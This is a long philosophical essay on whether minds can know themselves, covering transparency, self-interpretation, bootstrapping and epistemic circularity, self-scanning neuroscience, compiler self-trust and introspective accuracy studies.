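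Zahavi agrees with much of the Heidelberg School's work but complains that it mostly describes what self-awareness is not. Henrich and his colleague Manfred Frank later conceded that basic self-awareness has an internal structure, and that they could not explain how its elements hold together. It is also hard to see how an awareness with no division between observer and observed could develop into reflection, which has one. Examining this awareness turns it into an object, so the school had to infer its features from the failures of the reflection theory.

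Another proposal is that a single mental state represents both the coffee and itself. This removes the need for a second state to observe the first, and a third to observe the second. If Bermúdez is right that mental acts are never their own objects, no such state exists, although he acknowledges that others disagree. The diary entry about its own writing shows that a representation can include itself, so the proposal is at least coherent. But the entry is not aware of anything, so a defender still has to explain why a state that represents itself should give Ruth any awareness, and why she should take the state to be hers.

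The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that self-awareness is not a kind of perception. When Ruth sees a woman in a green coat on the monitor, she learns something about herself only if she identifies the woman as herself. Since that identification requires some earlier self-knowledge, not all self-knowledge can come from perception. Examples from Ludwig Wittgenstein, which Bermúdez discusses, show the difference. Someone looking in a mirror may mistake a bump on a neighbour's forehead for a bump on their own. But someone who feels a toothache cannot be right that somebody has a toothache and wrong only about who has it, because they have not identified anyone.

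Shoemaker's argument shows that people have some self-knowledge without identifying themselves, but it does not explain how they get it. Ernst Tugendhat looked for the explanation in language. The word "I" refers to whoever uses it, so a speaker who follows that rule cannot refer to the wrong person. Sá Pereira thinks the puzzle then returns, because the speaker has to know who is using the word. Ruth might understand the rule and still not realise that the voice saying "I am in pain" on an old recording is her own. Zahavi adds that, according to many developmental psychologists, infants have forms of self-experience long before they can say "I".

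Sá Pereira himself holds that people can refer to their embodied selves without any identification because each person is identical with their own body. The robot JP-B4, with its built-in location sensor, avoids the circle about recognition in a similar way. Henrich and Zahavi would say that this doesn't explain why an experience is present to someone as their own, which is what they most want to explain.

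### McGinn's missing property

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that human beings cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain, which he called P, accounts for it. A mind is cognitively closed to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons are no less real for that. McGinn thought that humans are closed to P, and he considered the ways in which they might reach it:

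1. Introspection acquaints people with their conscious states but not with how those states depend on the brain. However closely Ruth attends to a pain, she will not find any nerve cells.
2. Perception, with or without instruments, reveals the brain as an object in space, with a certain shape and structure. Nothing that anyone perceives there explains why it is conscious.
3. Inference cannot fill the gap. Scientists infer the existence of things they cannot see, such as molecules, but McGinn thought that they form these concepts by extending what they do see, so that a molecule is like a very small object. If they extend what they see in the brain, they will get only more physical features of the same kind.

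McGinn found some comfort in this conclusion. If P exists, consciousness is not miraculous, and it seems mysterious only because human minds are limited.

Bartlett's work suggests one objection, since he argues that people who try to refer to something beyond the reach of their concepts are trying to refer beyond their own powers of referring. But McGinn can pick out P by what it does, as whatever property makes brains conscious. People could talk about the cause of malaria in the same way long before they knew it was a parasite.

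The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor its answer, and electrons do not puzzle it. People do understand questions about consciousness, and language allows them to form and follow an unlimited number of new thoughts. McGinn could answer that people may understand a question without being able to understand its answer, as when someone blind from birth asks what red looks like. Still, Dennett's objection removes McGinn's most persuasive example, so McGinn's case has to rest on the three steps.

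Owen Flanagan, who named McGinn and those who agree with him the "new mysterians", attacked the third step in *Consciousness Reconsidered* (1992). He accepted that nobody will see the link between brain and consciousness by looking at a brain or by looking inward. But he argued that researchers don't have to draw inferences from brains alone. They can combine people's reports of their experiences with measurements of their behaviour and brains, and look for a theory that explains all of it.

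McGinn could reply that we could use such a theory to match brain states with experiences but still not understand why they go together. Their disagreement is then partly about what an explanation has to provide. The third step is doubtful in any case, because physicists have formed many concepts, such as the quantum state, through mathematics rather than by imagining smaller versions of things they can see.

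McGinn's argument does not depend on the mind being both the instrument and the object of study. If he is right, Ruth is no better placed to understand how a friend's brain, or a bat's, produces consciousness than how her own does. The circularity argument gives no reason why she could not understand her friend's. Cognitive closure also concerns only the link between the brain's structure and its conscious states, so Ruth could still know that she is tired and find out why she turned down the bank and how reliable her memory is. McGinn's argument also leaves open that a creature with other ways of forming concepts might use its own brain to grasp P in that brain.

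## The case that self-knowledge does not depend on looking inward

People may learn much of what they know about their own minds without observing themselves the way Comte's divided thinker and Ryle's diarist try to. Ruth could find out what she thinks of the publisher by thinking about the publisher, or she could interpret her own words and actions as she would a friend's. She could also let other people study her, since they are already outside her mind.

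### Looking at the world

The philosopher Gareth Evans wrote that if someone asked him whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if the question were whether there will be one (quoted in Conlan, Merlo and Wright, *Eyes Directed Outwards*). He would think about armies and treaties, not about himself. Philosophers call the question about belief transparent, because people look through it to the question about the world.

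Byrne and Boyle (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, debate how this could give anyone knowledge of their own mind. Alex Byrne thinks that people follow a rule, in which *p* stands for any statement:

*If p, believe that you believe that p.*

Ruth looks at the sky, concludes that it will rain, and infers that she believes it will rain. This looks like terrible reasoning, because a fact about the world is usually poor evidence that a particular person believes it. Peterson (2018), in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, a review of Byrne's book of that name, gives the example that the world's tallest living person is 8 feet 3 inches tall. That fact does not make it probable that any particular person believes it.

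But nobody can reason from a premise without believing it, so anyone who applies the rule gets a true conclusion, even if the premise is false. A man who believes a fortune-teller's prediction that he will meet a beautiful stranger can use the rule to conclude, correctly, that he believes it. Ruth reaches "I believe it will rain" only if she does believe it, so the fact that the rule always gives the right answer is not suspicious in the way that a ruler's agreement with itself is.

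The rule would also explain privileged access to beliefs. It works only for a person's own beliefs, since Ruth can't infer from the coming rain that her mother expects rain. It also requires only the abilities that people already use to think about the world. Byrne argues that a separate mechanism for detecting one's own mental states should sometimes break down. Some people would then reason perfectly well but have to work out their own wishes from their behaviour, and such people do not seem to exist.

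In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues that transparency arises because people make up their own minds. When Ruth weighs the evidence and settles on an answer, she knows what she believes because she has just decided what to believe. Byrne objects that most beliefs are settled long before anyone asks about them. He can tell that he believes Barack Obama was born in Hawaii by remembering that Obama was born there, without deliberating.

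Matthew Boyle defends Moran by arguing that anyone who understands speech must be able to weigh reasons for what they say, and can therefore know their beliefs in Moran's way. He concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is fundamental. Byrne replies that the same abilities would support his own rule, which covers remembered beliefs as well as new ones.

The main objection to Byrne's rule is that a bad inference cannot produce knowledge, even if its conclusion is always true. Barnett (2014), in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, accepts that the rule is reliable but denies that it can justify anyone's belief about their own beliefs. Peterson adds that Ruth might notice that her only ground for the conclusion is a fact about the weather, and that this is poor evidence about her. If she did, it would be odd to say she still knew what she believed. Byrne thinks a belief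 can be knowledge without good evidence if it could not easily have been false. The dispute is partly about what to call knowledge, and a method that is hardly ever wrong would be useful to Ruth either way.

Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, raises the more practical problem that thinking about a question may create a belief instead of revealing one. If someone asks Ruth whether she believes printed books have a future, and she has never considered it, she may think briefly, decide that they do, and say yes. Her answer is true, but it doesn't show what she believed before the question. Byrne accepts this limit, since his rule covers only the belief a person has while applying it. Vidal (2019), in *El autoconocimiento de las creencias*, describes a case of self-deception in which someone follows the rule and comes to believe that they believe something they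 don't.

### Wants, pains and past motives

Byrne wants to explain all self-knowledge this way. On his account, a person finds out whether she wants to go to a concert by considering whether going would be desirable. She finds out what she intends by considering what she will do, and infers "I intend to go" from "I will go".

The second inference often fails. A student who has skipped the lectures knows that he will fail the exam, and a marathon runner knows that she will wear down her shoes, but neither intends these results. To avoid this problem, Byrne excludes beliefs about the future that rest on evidence. The runner expects worn shoes because she knows what a marathon does to them, whereas she believes she will run because she has decided to. To apply the rule correctly, she therefore has to know something about the grounds of her own beliefs, and Byrne hopes to explain this knowledge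 with his original rule.

Sensations are harder for this view to explain, because people seem to find them by looking inward. According to Byrne, a pain in the elbow is a disturbance in the elbow, and people know that they feel it by attending to the elbow, not the mind. But Ruth could learn from an X-ray that her elbow was damaged without feeling anything. To know that she is in pain, she has to recognise the disturbance as painful, and Peterson thinks the simplest explanation of how she does so is that it hurts. In that case she already knows about the feeling the rule was supposed to reveal.

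The transparency account has a similar problem with seeing. Someone holding a ripe tomato in the dark may know that there is a red tomato there, but would be wrong to infer that they see it. In *Knowing What You Believe*, Cassam argues that the account doesn't cover passing thoughts either. If the idea of rain merely crosses Ruth's mind, she can't learn that she had this thought by checking whether it will rain.

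The account helps least with Ruth's original question, why she turned down the bank. She can consider which job is better, but that will tell her what she thinks now, not what moved her a month ago. She may not remember her reason either. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Byrne quotes, observed that when people remember having meant to do something, they recall "a few scanty items at most", which do not add up to the intention. If Ruth chose the publisher because it rang first, she won't discover that by thinking about the merits of publishing.

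### Interpreting oneself as one interprets others

Ryle thought that people find out about themselves in much the same ways as they find out about others. According to a review of Peter Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ryle allowed that people usually have more information about themselves, but held that some things are easier to learn about somebody else. The obvious objection is that nobody has to watch their own behaviour to know that they are thinking about the weather. Ryle replied that people talk to themselves silently, and can learn what they are thinking from what they say.

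Carruthers (2011) develops this into a psychological theory. He argues that all knowledge of one's own beliefs, judgements and decisions comes from mindreading, the faculty people use to work out what others think and want. On his account, this faculty interprets in context only what the senses and imagination supply, such as sights, sounds, mental images and inner speech, and has no direct access to the beliefs, judgements and decisions themselves.

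When Ruth says to herself "I'd be bored at the bank", her mindreading faculty uses the sentence to attribute a thought to her, much as it would attribute one to a friend who said the same thing aloud. But Carruthers thinks she can know without interpretation what she sees, hears and feels, including current feelings of wanting something. He also concludes that there are hardly any conscious beliefs or decisions.

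If this is right, we still need to explain why people feel that they know their thoughts directly. Carruthers suggests that the faculty uses two shortcuts. It assumes that someone who thinks they are in a mental state is in it, and that someone who thinks they are not is not. Ruth sometimes stops to wonder whether a friend is joking or lying, but with her own inner speech, the shortcuts lead her to accept the first interpretation, so she never notices that she is interpreting.

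The theory predicts that people will misread their own thoughts when the clues are misleading, and that their mistakes will resemble those they make about other people. Carruthers's main example is a type of experiment in which students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Some sign a statement that they are writing freely, while the researchers lead the others to think they have little choice. The two groups argue equally well, but afterwards only those who felt free say they oppose higher fees less, or even support them. If the researchers first ask how important the issue is, these students call it unimportant and then say they oppose the increase as much as ever.

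Carruthers thinks that these students feel bad because they have freely done something harmful. They try out possible answers to the questionnaire and give the one that feels right. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would realise they were lying and feel worse, but they feel better.

Perhaps the students changed their minds when asked and reported the new opinion accurately. Carruthers replies that the question could not plausibly produce a new belief. Gertler's point about transparency suggests how it could, since people who reconsider a question may reach a new answer, and these students have a reason to want one. The students' opinions change only when someone asks about them, which fits either explanation.

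Other philosophers, including Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman, accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, but hold that at other times people know their thoughts directly. Carruthers objects that nobody has explained when each method operates. Many of the known mistakes concern ordinary thoughts that people should have been attending to, where direct access ought to work best. The objection shows a serious gap in the mixed view, but it doesn't show that direct access never happens.

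A philosopher replying to Carruthers asked how inner speech could count as evidence. If Ruth silently says "University fees should not be raised", she can infer that she believes it only if she has some reason to think that her inner speech usually matches her beliefs. She could have learned this from other people, even though it seems that she would already have had to know some of her beliefs in another way to check it. People who say that it will rain tend to take an umbrella, and so does she after saying it to herself.

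Carruthers and Byrne disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that people know what they see by attending to the world, but Carruthers rejects this account for belief. Suppose Ruth asks herself whether whales are mammals. If the answer comes as a sentence in her head, he thinks she is expressing a belief, not detecting one. If it comes silently, she must have an inner sense to know that she has made the judgement.

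The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that ordinary reasoning doesn't need an inner sense that detects beliefs. Ruth can infer "whales breathe air" from "whales are mammals" without first detecting that she believes whales are mammals, so it is unclear why she would have to detect that belief before concluding "I believe that whales are mammals".

The reviewer also notes that people who interpret their own minds can still have a large advantage over anyone else interpreting them. Ruth is always present when she acts, and only she can hear her inner speech. But Carruthers warns that more information doesn't always lead to better conclusions.

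On his account, Comte's problem about an organ observing itself mostly disappears, because one faculty interprets what the others produce. The account also covers the causes of a choice, where Byrne's rule doesn't help, but it gives little reason to expect accuracy there. Ruth would explain her decision by asking what would make sense of it, and a friend who knew the facts could do the same.

### Study by other minds and copies

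The circularity argument assumes that a mind has no instrument except itself, but Ruth and her friend can study each other's brains. This removes nearly all of the argument against knowledge of the kind, meaning knowledge of how human brains work in general. A biologist who finds out how nerve cells store memories by studying other people has learned something that applies to the biologist too. The argument then gives no more reason to expect failure with brains than with livers. A limit that all human minds share, such as the one McGinn proposed, could still block such knowledge.

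People can also pool what they learn. Hayek worried whether an explanation of a brain could fit into a brain, but no single person has to hold all of it. One researcher may understand vision and another memory, while books and computers store the details. Nobody might then understand the whole brain, but the same may be true of an airliner, and circularity is not the reason there. Ruth can still look up the part she needs.

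Understanding an individual takes more work, because other people's brains don't contain the particular connections and memories that led Ruth to the publisher. Researchers would have to study Ruth herself and tell her the results, which she would know second-hand, as she knows her blood type. They could tell her about her structure and habits, and even what influenced a choice if they could vary the circumstances and see what she did. But a full description of her present state would go out of date as she read it, and she could react to a forecast by doing the opposite.

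For a computer program, the difference between the individual and the kind is much smaller. An exact copy has the same code, so whatever a program learns about the copy's code is also true of its own. With enough extra memory, the program can stop the copy at any step, read its entire state and run it on one input after another. If the program is deterministic, these runs also show how it would have behaved from the same starting point with the same inputs.

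But the two copies are no longer in the same state, because the one doing the study has taken in information about the other. Wolpert's theorem also shows that if their setups are independent, they can't both be guaranteed to infer each other's conclusions. And any error in the text will be in both copies. The same is true of a language model that interprets the activations of its own copy.

### Can a brain gather evidence about itself?

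Battaglia and colleagues accept that one brain can study another but deny that this solves the problem. In their argument, which concerns consciousness, a researcher can observe someone else's behaviour and brain activity and treat "you are conscious" as a hypothesis that explains them. The difficulty comes when the researcher asks whether the hypothesis also applies to "me", because, in their view, the boundary around a brain hides its workings from that brain; for example, nobody can hear the cells firing in their own auditory cortex.

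Many philosophers hold almost the reverse, that I can have evidence that I am conscious but can always doubt whether you are. Battaglia and colleagues explain the conflict by distinguishing two versions of the hypothesis. The physical version concerns what a brain does, and only perception can support it. The introspective version concerns what it is like to be someone, and only introspection can support it. Following the philosopher David Papineau, they treat these as two ways of thinking about the same thing. They find this paradoxical because evidence for one version should also be evidence for the other, yet they think it cannot be.

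The claim about the boundary is hard to reconcile with what researchers already do. *A dense longitudinal multimodal single-subject rs-fMRI dataset acquired by self-administered scanning* (2026) describes 85 hours of recordings that Petrovskiy made of his own brain activity over 11 months. In 125 of the 128 standard sessions, he started the scans himself while lying on the scanner bed, with no operator present. The scanner picked up signals outside his head, and he could study the results with his eyes, as he would anyone else's.

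Petrovskiy also noted whether he had slept during a scan, and he calculated from the images how far his head had moved between consecutive images. The average was 0.13 millimetres when he was awake with his eyes open, 0.18 when he was awake with them closed, and 0.29 when he had been asleep for most of the scan. His reports agree with the measurements, which gives some reason to trust both. Causes are harder to identify, because he was coming off an antidepressant as spring turned to summer, and he warns that the recordings cannot separate the effects of the drug from those of the season.

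In *Effortless awareness*, Garrison, Santoyo and colleagues (2013) showed ten experienced meditators their own brain activity almost as it happened. The meditators, who averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice, lay in a scanner and watched a graph of activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region that is active when people think about themselves. The researchers told them that the graph might correspond with their experience, and asked after each one-minute run how well it did. Later, the researchers asked them to make the graph go down, and then up.

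Activity tended to fall when the meditators reported effortless, undistracted awareness, and to rise when they reported being distracted or trying to control their experience. Raising the graph on purpose could be difficult. *What about the “Self” is Processed in the Posterior Cingulate Cortex?* quotes one meditator who tried thinking about wedding plans and then about babies, but the graph mostly went down. The meditator wondered whether they had been concentrating too much, and complained, "I can't get the self to kick in when I'm told to". The measurement prompted the meditator to reconsider what they had been doing mentally and revise their account of it. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Neurophenomenology*, which Battaglia and colleagues cite, presents the experiment as a way of using physiological data to guide the study of experience.

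The evidence is weaker than it could be because the meditators had seen the graph before they explained how it matched their experience, and the student looked at the graphs while classifying their reports. The meditators or the student might have found a match because they were looking for one. *Meditation and neurofeedback*, a review of such studies, calls the evidence preliminary because the samples are small and few studies have adequate controls.

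Even so, these experiments suggest what is wrong with the paradox. Two hypotheses about the same thing share their evidence only for someone who knows they are about the same thing. Ruth may have heard that the woman at number 12 plays the trumpet, but she has no evidence that her dentist does until she learns that her dentist lives at number 12. Reports and recordings from the same person can link a feeling to a pattern of brain activity in the same way.

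McGinn could still say that this link doesn't explain why the activity involves any feeling at all, but that question is just as hard to answer about somebody else's brain.

Northoff's *Brain paradox* (2025), a three-page comment subtitled "Timescales matter!", responded to Battaglia and colleagues by focusing on time. In his wider work, Northoff proposes that brain activity and experience share a structure in time, which would give recordings and reports something in common to compare. Timescales matter in the meditation study because the graph added a new bar every two seconds and lagged two to four seconds behind brain activity. A meditator could match it to a ten-second spell of distraction, but hardly to a thought that lasted half a second.

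## Whether a faculty can establish its own reliability

A system can describe itself correctly without being able to tell that the description is correct. If someone edits the self-printing program, it still prints its old text, and Ruth may be sincerely wrong about why she chose the publisher. To judge how far to trust her account, she has to find out how reliable her memory and introspection are, using only her own faculties. Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, but Ruth only needs evidence that her faculties are reliable.

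### Alston on basic sources

The simplest way to show that a faculty is reliable is to check its record. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, tries this with sense perception. Suppose someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Alston can look for himself to see whether the belief is true, but then he is relying on perception to test perception. A camera doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to look at the photograph. Arguments from success have the same flaw. Perception helps people predict events, which suggests that it is reliable, but they also use perception to check whether the predictions came true.

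Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises that come from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he does not claim to have proved it. Arguments like the one about the goldfinch are epistemically circular because anyone who accepts their premises is already relying on perception, even though none of the premises states that perception is reliable.

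Alston argues that if Ruth is justified in believing that there is a goldfinch outside simply because she seems to see one and has no reason for doubt, she doesn't have to establish beforehand that her eyesight is reliable. Many beliefs of this kind can then support the conclusion that it is. The argument will not persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because they will not accept its premises. Ruth also can't defend all her beliefs at once by justifying every premise she uses, because she will soon have to rely on the claim she set out to support. Alston compares her to someone tying things down with ropes, who can tie down any one object but not every rope she uses to do it.

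Alston later emphasized the limits of such arguments. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he admits that a crystal-ball gazer could also say that if crystal balls are reliable, their record will show it. People ask whether a source is reliable because they want to tell good sources from bad ones, and this answer, "a stone instead of bread", doesn't help them do that.

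### The driver and the fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published an example in 2000 that makes this kind of argument look much worse. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets it out step by step. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has no evidence about whether it is. One morning she reasons:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.

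Suppose a driver writes down what her fuel gauge reads each morning, and next to it how much fuel is in the tank. Her only evidence for the second entry is the first. After many mornings she has a long list of correct readings and no errors, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank with a dipstick. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

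*Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010) gives a version about colour vision. Someone who has no idea whether their colour vision works looks at a series of cards. The first looks red, so they conclude that it is red and that their colour vision worked. They do the same with the other cards and conclude that their colour vision was right every time.

It is surprisingly hard to say which step is wrong. If Roxanne knows that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, it would be odd to deny that she can know the two match. If she knows that the gauge has been right every time, it would also be odd to deny that she can conclude it is reliable. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) argues that anyone who rejects one of these steps must explain what other attitude Roxanne could reasonably take to the conclusion. He prefers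 to reject the start of the argument, because he thinks she should not have believed the gauge until she had some reason to think it reliable.

Wright (2012), in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement*, notes that evidence can make the premises of a valid argument more likely while making its conclusion less likely. Suppose Roxanne's tank is full on half of all mornings, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the gauge is stuck on "full". Otherwise it works perfectly. Before she looks, the chance that today's reading will be right is 95 per cent, because it will be wrong only if the gauge is stuck and the tank isn't full. When she sees that it reads "full", the chance that the tank is full rises from 50 to 91 per cent, but the chance that the reading is right falls from 95 to 91 per cent, because a stuck gauge was more likely than a working one to read "full". The reading is therefore evidence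 that her tank is full, but she can't count it as a success for the gauge.

Titelbaum thinks that bootstrapping breaks the old rule that a test cannot count in favour of a claim if it could not have counted against it. In his example, a king hears an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his real conquests, or to invent convincing ones if he has none. The stories happen to be true, but the king has no more reason than before to believe the rumour, because he would have heard such stories either way.

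Vogel had questioned this rule because people know that they are conscious, even though their way of knowing it could never give the answer "no". Titelbaum replies that the rule concerns investigations meant to give someone a justified belief they previously lacked. Anyone able to investigate anything already has good reason to believe that they are conscious.

### Ways out and their costs

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. This explains how a toddler can know that the cat is on the chair without any beliefs about the reliability of eyesight. In *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, Altschul (2012) argues that theories that demand more make knowledge too intellectual. But simple reliabilism also implies that Roxanne's final conclusion is justified, because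 every process she used was in fact reliable. In *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, Becker (2013) attributes this result to too crude an understanding of "reliable". A better definition would have to let Roxanne learn about her petrol from the gauge without letting her use the gauge's own readings to learn that it is reliable.

The alternative is to require that people know a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. Wright (2011), in *Frictional Coherentism*, describes the difficulty that knowing perception is reliable seems to depend on what people have learned by perceiving. If people need each kind of knowledge before they can have the other, they can have neither. James Van Cleve concludes that philosophers must choose between bootstrapping and scepticism, and some would rather put up with bootstrapping.

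Crispin Wright tries to avoid this choice with default entitlement. In his view, people may trust perception without evidence that it is reliable, because no inquiry could begin otherwise. They have no such entitlement to trust a fuel gauge, so Roxanne's reasoning fails at line 2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this only makes it practical to trust perception. A sceptic can accept that and still deny that there is any reason to think perception reliable. Entitlement also does little to help Ruth, who wants to know how good her introspection is. If she is entitled to trust it by default, she would be just as entitled to trust it if it were worse.

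The remaining reply is that beliefs support one another. Ernest Sosa holds that people reach a higher grade of knowledge when their beliefs form a coherent whole that includes a view of how reliable their sources are. But Roxanne can get such a view by the same reasoning that caused the trouble, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Her belief in the gauge will then fit perfectly with her beliefs about its readings. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the sources could easily have disagreed. A dipstick works differently from a gauge, so a fault in the gauge is unlikely to come with a matching fault in the dipstick. Even this kind of agreement never gives Roxanne certainty, and she has to rely on some of her sources to judge how independent they are.

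### How much a check is worth

Probability theory can measure what different checks can achieve. New evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose Ruth thinks it equally likely that her memory of who said what in meetings is 90 per cent accurate or that it is no better than a coin toss. She asks herself whether her memory is good. If she would say yes in either case, the likelihood ratio of that answer is 1, so the odds stay even however often she asks.

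Now suppose she writes down which of two colleagues made each of ten remarks, and then compares her answers with recordings. Nine are right. The probability of that result is

- 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.387 if her memory is 90 per cent accurate;
- 10 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0098 if she is guessing.

The ratio is about 40, so the odds are now about 40 to 1 in favour of her memory. The same result does little to rule out smaller faults, because a memory that was 80 per cent accurate would get nine right with a probability of 0.268.

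Ruth's test is still circular in Alston's sense, since she relied on her hearing to listen to the recordings and on her eyesight to read her answers. But the test could have shown that her memory was unreliable. For a bad memory to go undetected, she would have had to mishear the recordings in just the places where her answers were wrong.

Without recordings, she might use the notes that she wrote after each meeting. If she got the wrong impression at the time, her notes and her memory may contain the same mistakes. Suppose that, if her memory is bad, there is a 10 per cent chance that the notes share its fault, in which case they are as likely to agree with it nine times out of ten as good notes would be to agree with a good memory. The probability of nine matches with a bad memory is then 0.1 × 0.387 + 0.9 × 0.0098, or about 0.048. The odds rise only to about 8 to 1. Other chances of a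 shared fault give these results:

| Chance that the checker shares the fault | Odds after nine matches in ten |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 40 to 1 |
| 1 per cent | 29 to 1 |
| 10 per cent | 8 to 1 |
| 50 per cent | 2 to 1 |
| 100 per cent | even |

Checking more answers against the same notes hardly helps. With a 10 per cent chance of a shared fault, the odds cannot rise above 10 to 1, because a shared fault would explain any amount of agreement. Eighteen matches in twenty would bring the odds to 9.9 to 1. If Ruth checked ten answers against her notes and another ten against a colleague's, with nine matches each time, the odds would reach about 66 to 1. This assumes that the colleague's notes also have a 10 per cent chance of sharing the fault, but for unrelated reasons.

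Cohen discusses a case in which Starla already knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads its first sentence, believes it, counts that as a success and becomes slightly more confident about the next sentence. She is not entitled even to this small increase, because she expected the first sentence to be true before she opened the paper and has since learned only what it says.

### What a faculty reveals by contradicting itself

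A faculty can nevertheless provide evidence against itself. If Ruth remembers that Anna suggested the new cover, and a week later remembers that Ben, not Anna, suggested it, at least one of her memories is wrong. She can know this without a recording, although she would need one to find out which.

Reasoning gives an even clearer case. Suppose someone reasons to the conclusion "my reasoning has gone wrong at least once". The conclusion must be true, because if it were false, their reasoning would have gone wrong in reaching it. The conclusion "my reasoning has never gone wrong" has no such guarantee, since faulty reasoning could produce it as easily as good reasoning.

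Barnett's example of an island of knights, knaves and fools shows that a faculty may prove little about its reliability by passing its own test. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. A visitor asks a stranger whether he is a knight. A knight says yes, and so does a knave, because for him yes is the wrong answer. Only a fool could say no, so a no would prove that the stranger is a fool. If the three types are equally common, a yes raises both the chance that he is a knight and the chance that he is a knave from 33 to 40 per cent.

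The visitor could also ask ten questions and then repeat them. A fool who had forgotten his first answers would repeat all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, whereas a knave always would. Consistency is therefore good evidence against random error but no evidence against systematic error. Alvin Goldman points out that randomly unreliable eyesight would give people masses of conflicting beliefs. Cohen accepts that a lack of conflict is some evidence that colour vision works, but adds that someone to whom red things always looked green might never run into a conflict. Similarly, if Ruth always credits good ideas to her favourite colleague, her memories may agree perfectly and still be wrong.

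### A compiler that rebuilds itself

Programmers face this problem with compilers, which translate the source code people write into the machine code computers run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, and use the current version to build the next. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why reading such a compiler's source code cannot establish that the compiler is sound. Its machine code may contain a fault that makes the compiler insert the same fault into each new version it builds, even when the source code is clean.

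Rebuilding the compiler with itself is no better a test than Roxanne's morning checks with the gauge, because a faulty compiler may also reproduce its own machine code exactly, as a sound one will.

David A. Wheeler published a remedy in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. It requires a second compiler, *T*, whose origin is independent of the suspect compiler, *A*.

1. *T* translates *A*'s source code, which produces a new compiler, *B*. Its machine code will look different from *A*'s, because *T* has its own way of translating, but *B* should behave as *A*'s source code specifies.
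2. *B* translates *A*'s source code again.
3. The programmer compares the result with *A*'s existing machine code, bit by bit.

If *A* is sound, it and *B* follow the same source code, so they translate that code into identical machine code. If *A* has a hidden fault and *T* does not, the outputs of *A* and *B* will differ. A difference can also have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that adds the date to everything it produces.

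*T* may have faults, as long as they don't affect this test. It must not have the same hidden fault as *A*, which it might if someone originally built it with an ancestor of *A*. A match shows only that *A*'s machine code corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source code to check it for faults.

### Thermometers before there was a standard

Ruth has no source code to give to a second compiler, and for many of her faculties she has no trusted standard either. The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes a similar problem faced by the makers of early thermometers. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the true temperature at several points, and for that they needed a thermometer they could trust. The freezing and boiling points of water gave them only two marks on the scale, and the boiling point varied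 with air pressure and the kind of vessel.

People first judged temperature by their own sense of hot and cold. This sense was crude, but it was good enough to show that liquid in a glass tube generally rises as things get warmer. The tubes were more consistent than the sense, so people then used them to correct it. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, but a thermometer gives only one reading. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, people use a standard they know is imperfect to develop a better one, which they may then use to find errors in the earlier one.

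In the 1840s, the French scientist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing any true temperatures, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. If two of them give different readings in the same bath, at least one must be wrong. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities. Regnault therefore preferred air, although he knew that instruments that agree can share an error. Later physicists found a small shared error by comparing gas thermometers with a temperature scale that Lord Kelvin had derived from the theory of heat. They calculated the corrections from experiments in which they had measured temperatures with ordinary, uncorrected thermometers.

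## How accurate people's reports about their own minds are

Researchers can check what people say about their own minds by controlling something that may affect how those people think. If a researcher changes one detail for a randomly chosen half of a group and the two halves then behave differently, the change probably caused the difference, whatever the people say. This method works better for reports about why someone did something than for reports about what an experience is like, because nobody else can control or measure the experience directly.

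### The causes of a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nearly all of them denied that position had mattered.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs doubled the share of students who gave answers such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent on average. The students remembered the pairs, but explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. People also reported influences that had no effect. When a power saw was running outside during a film, 55 per cent of the viewers said the noise had lowered at least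 one of their ratings, but the ratings were no lower than those of people who had watched without the noise.

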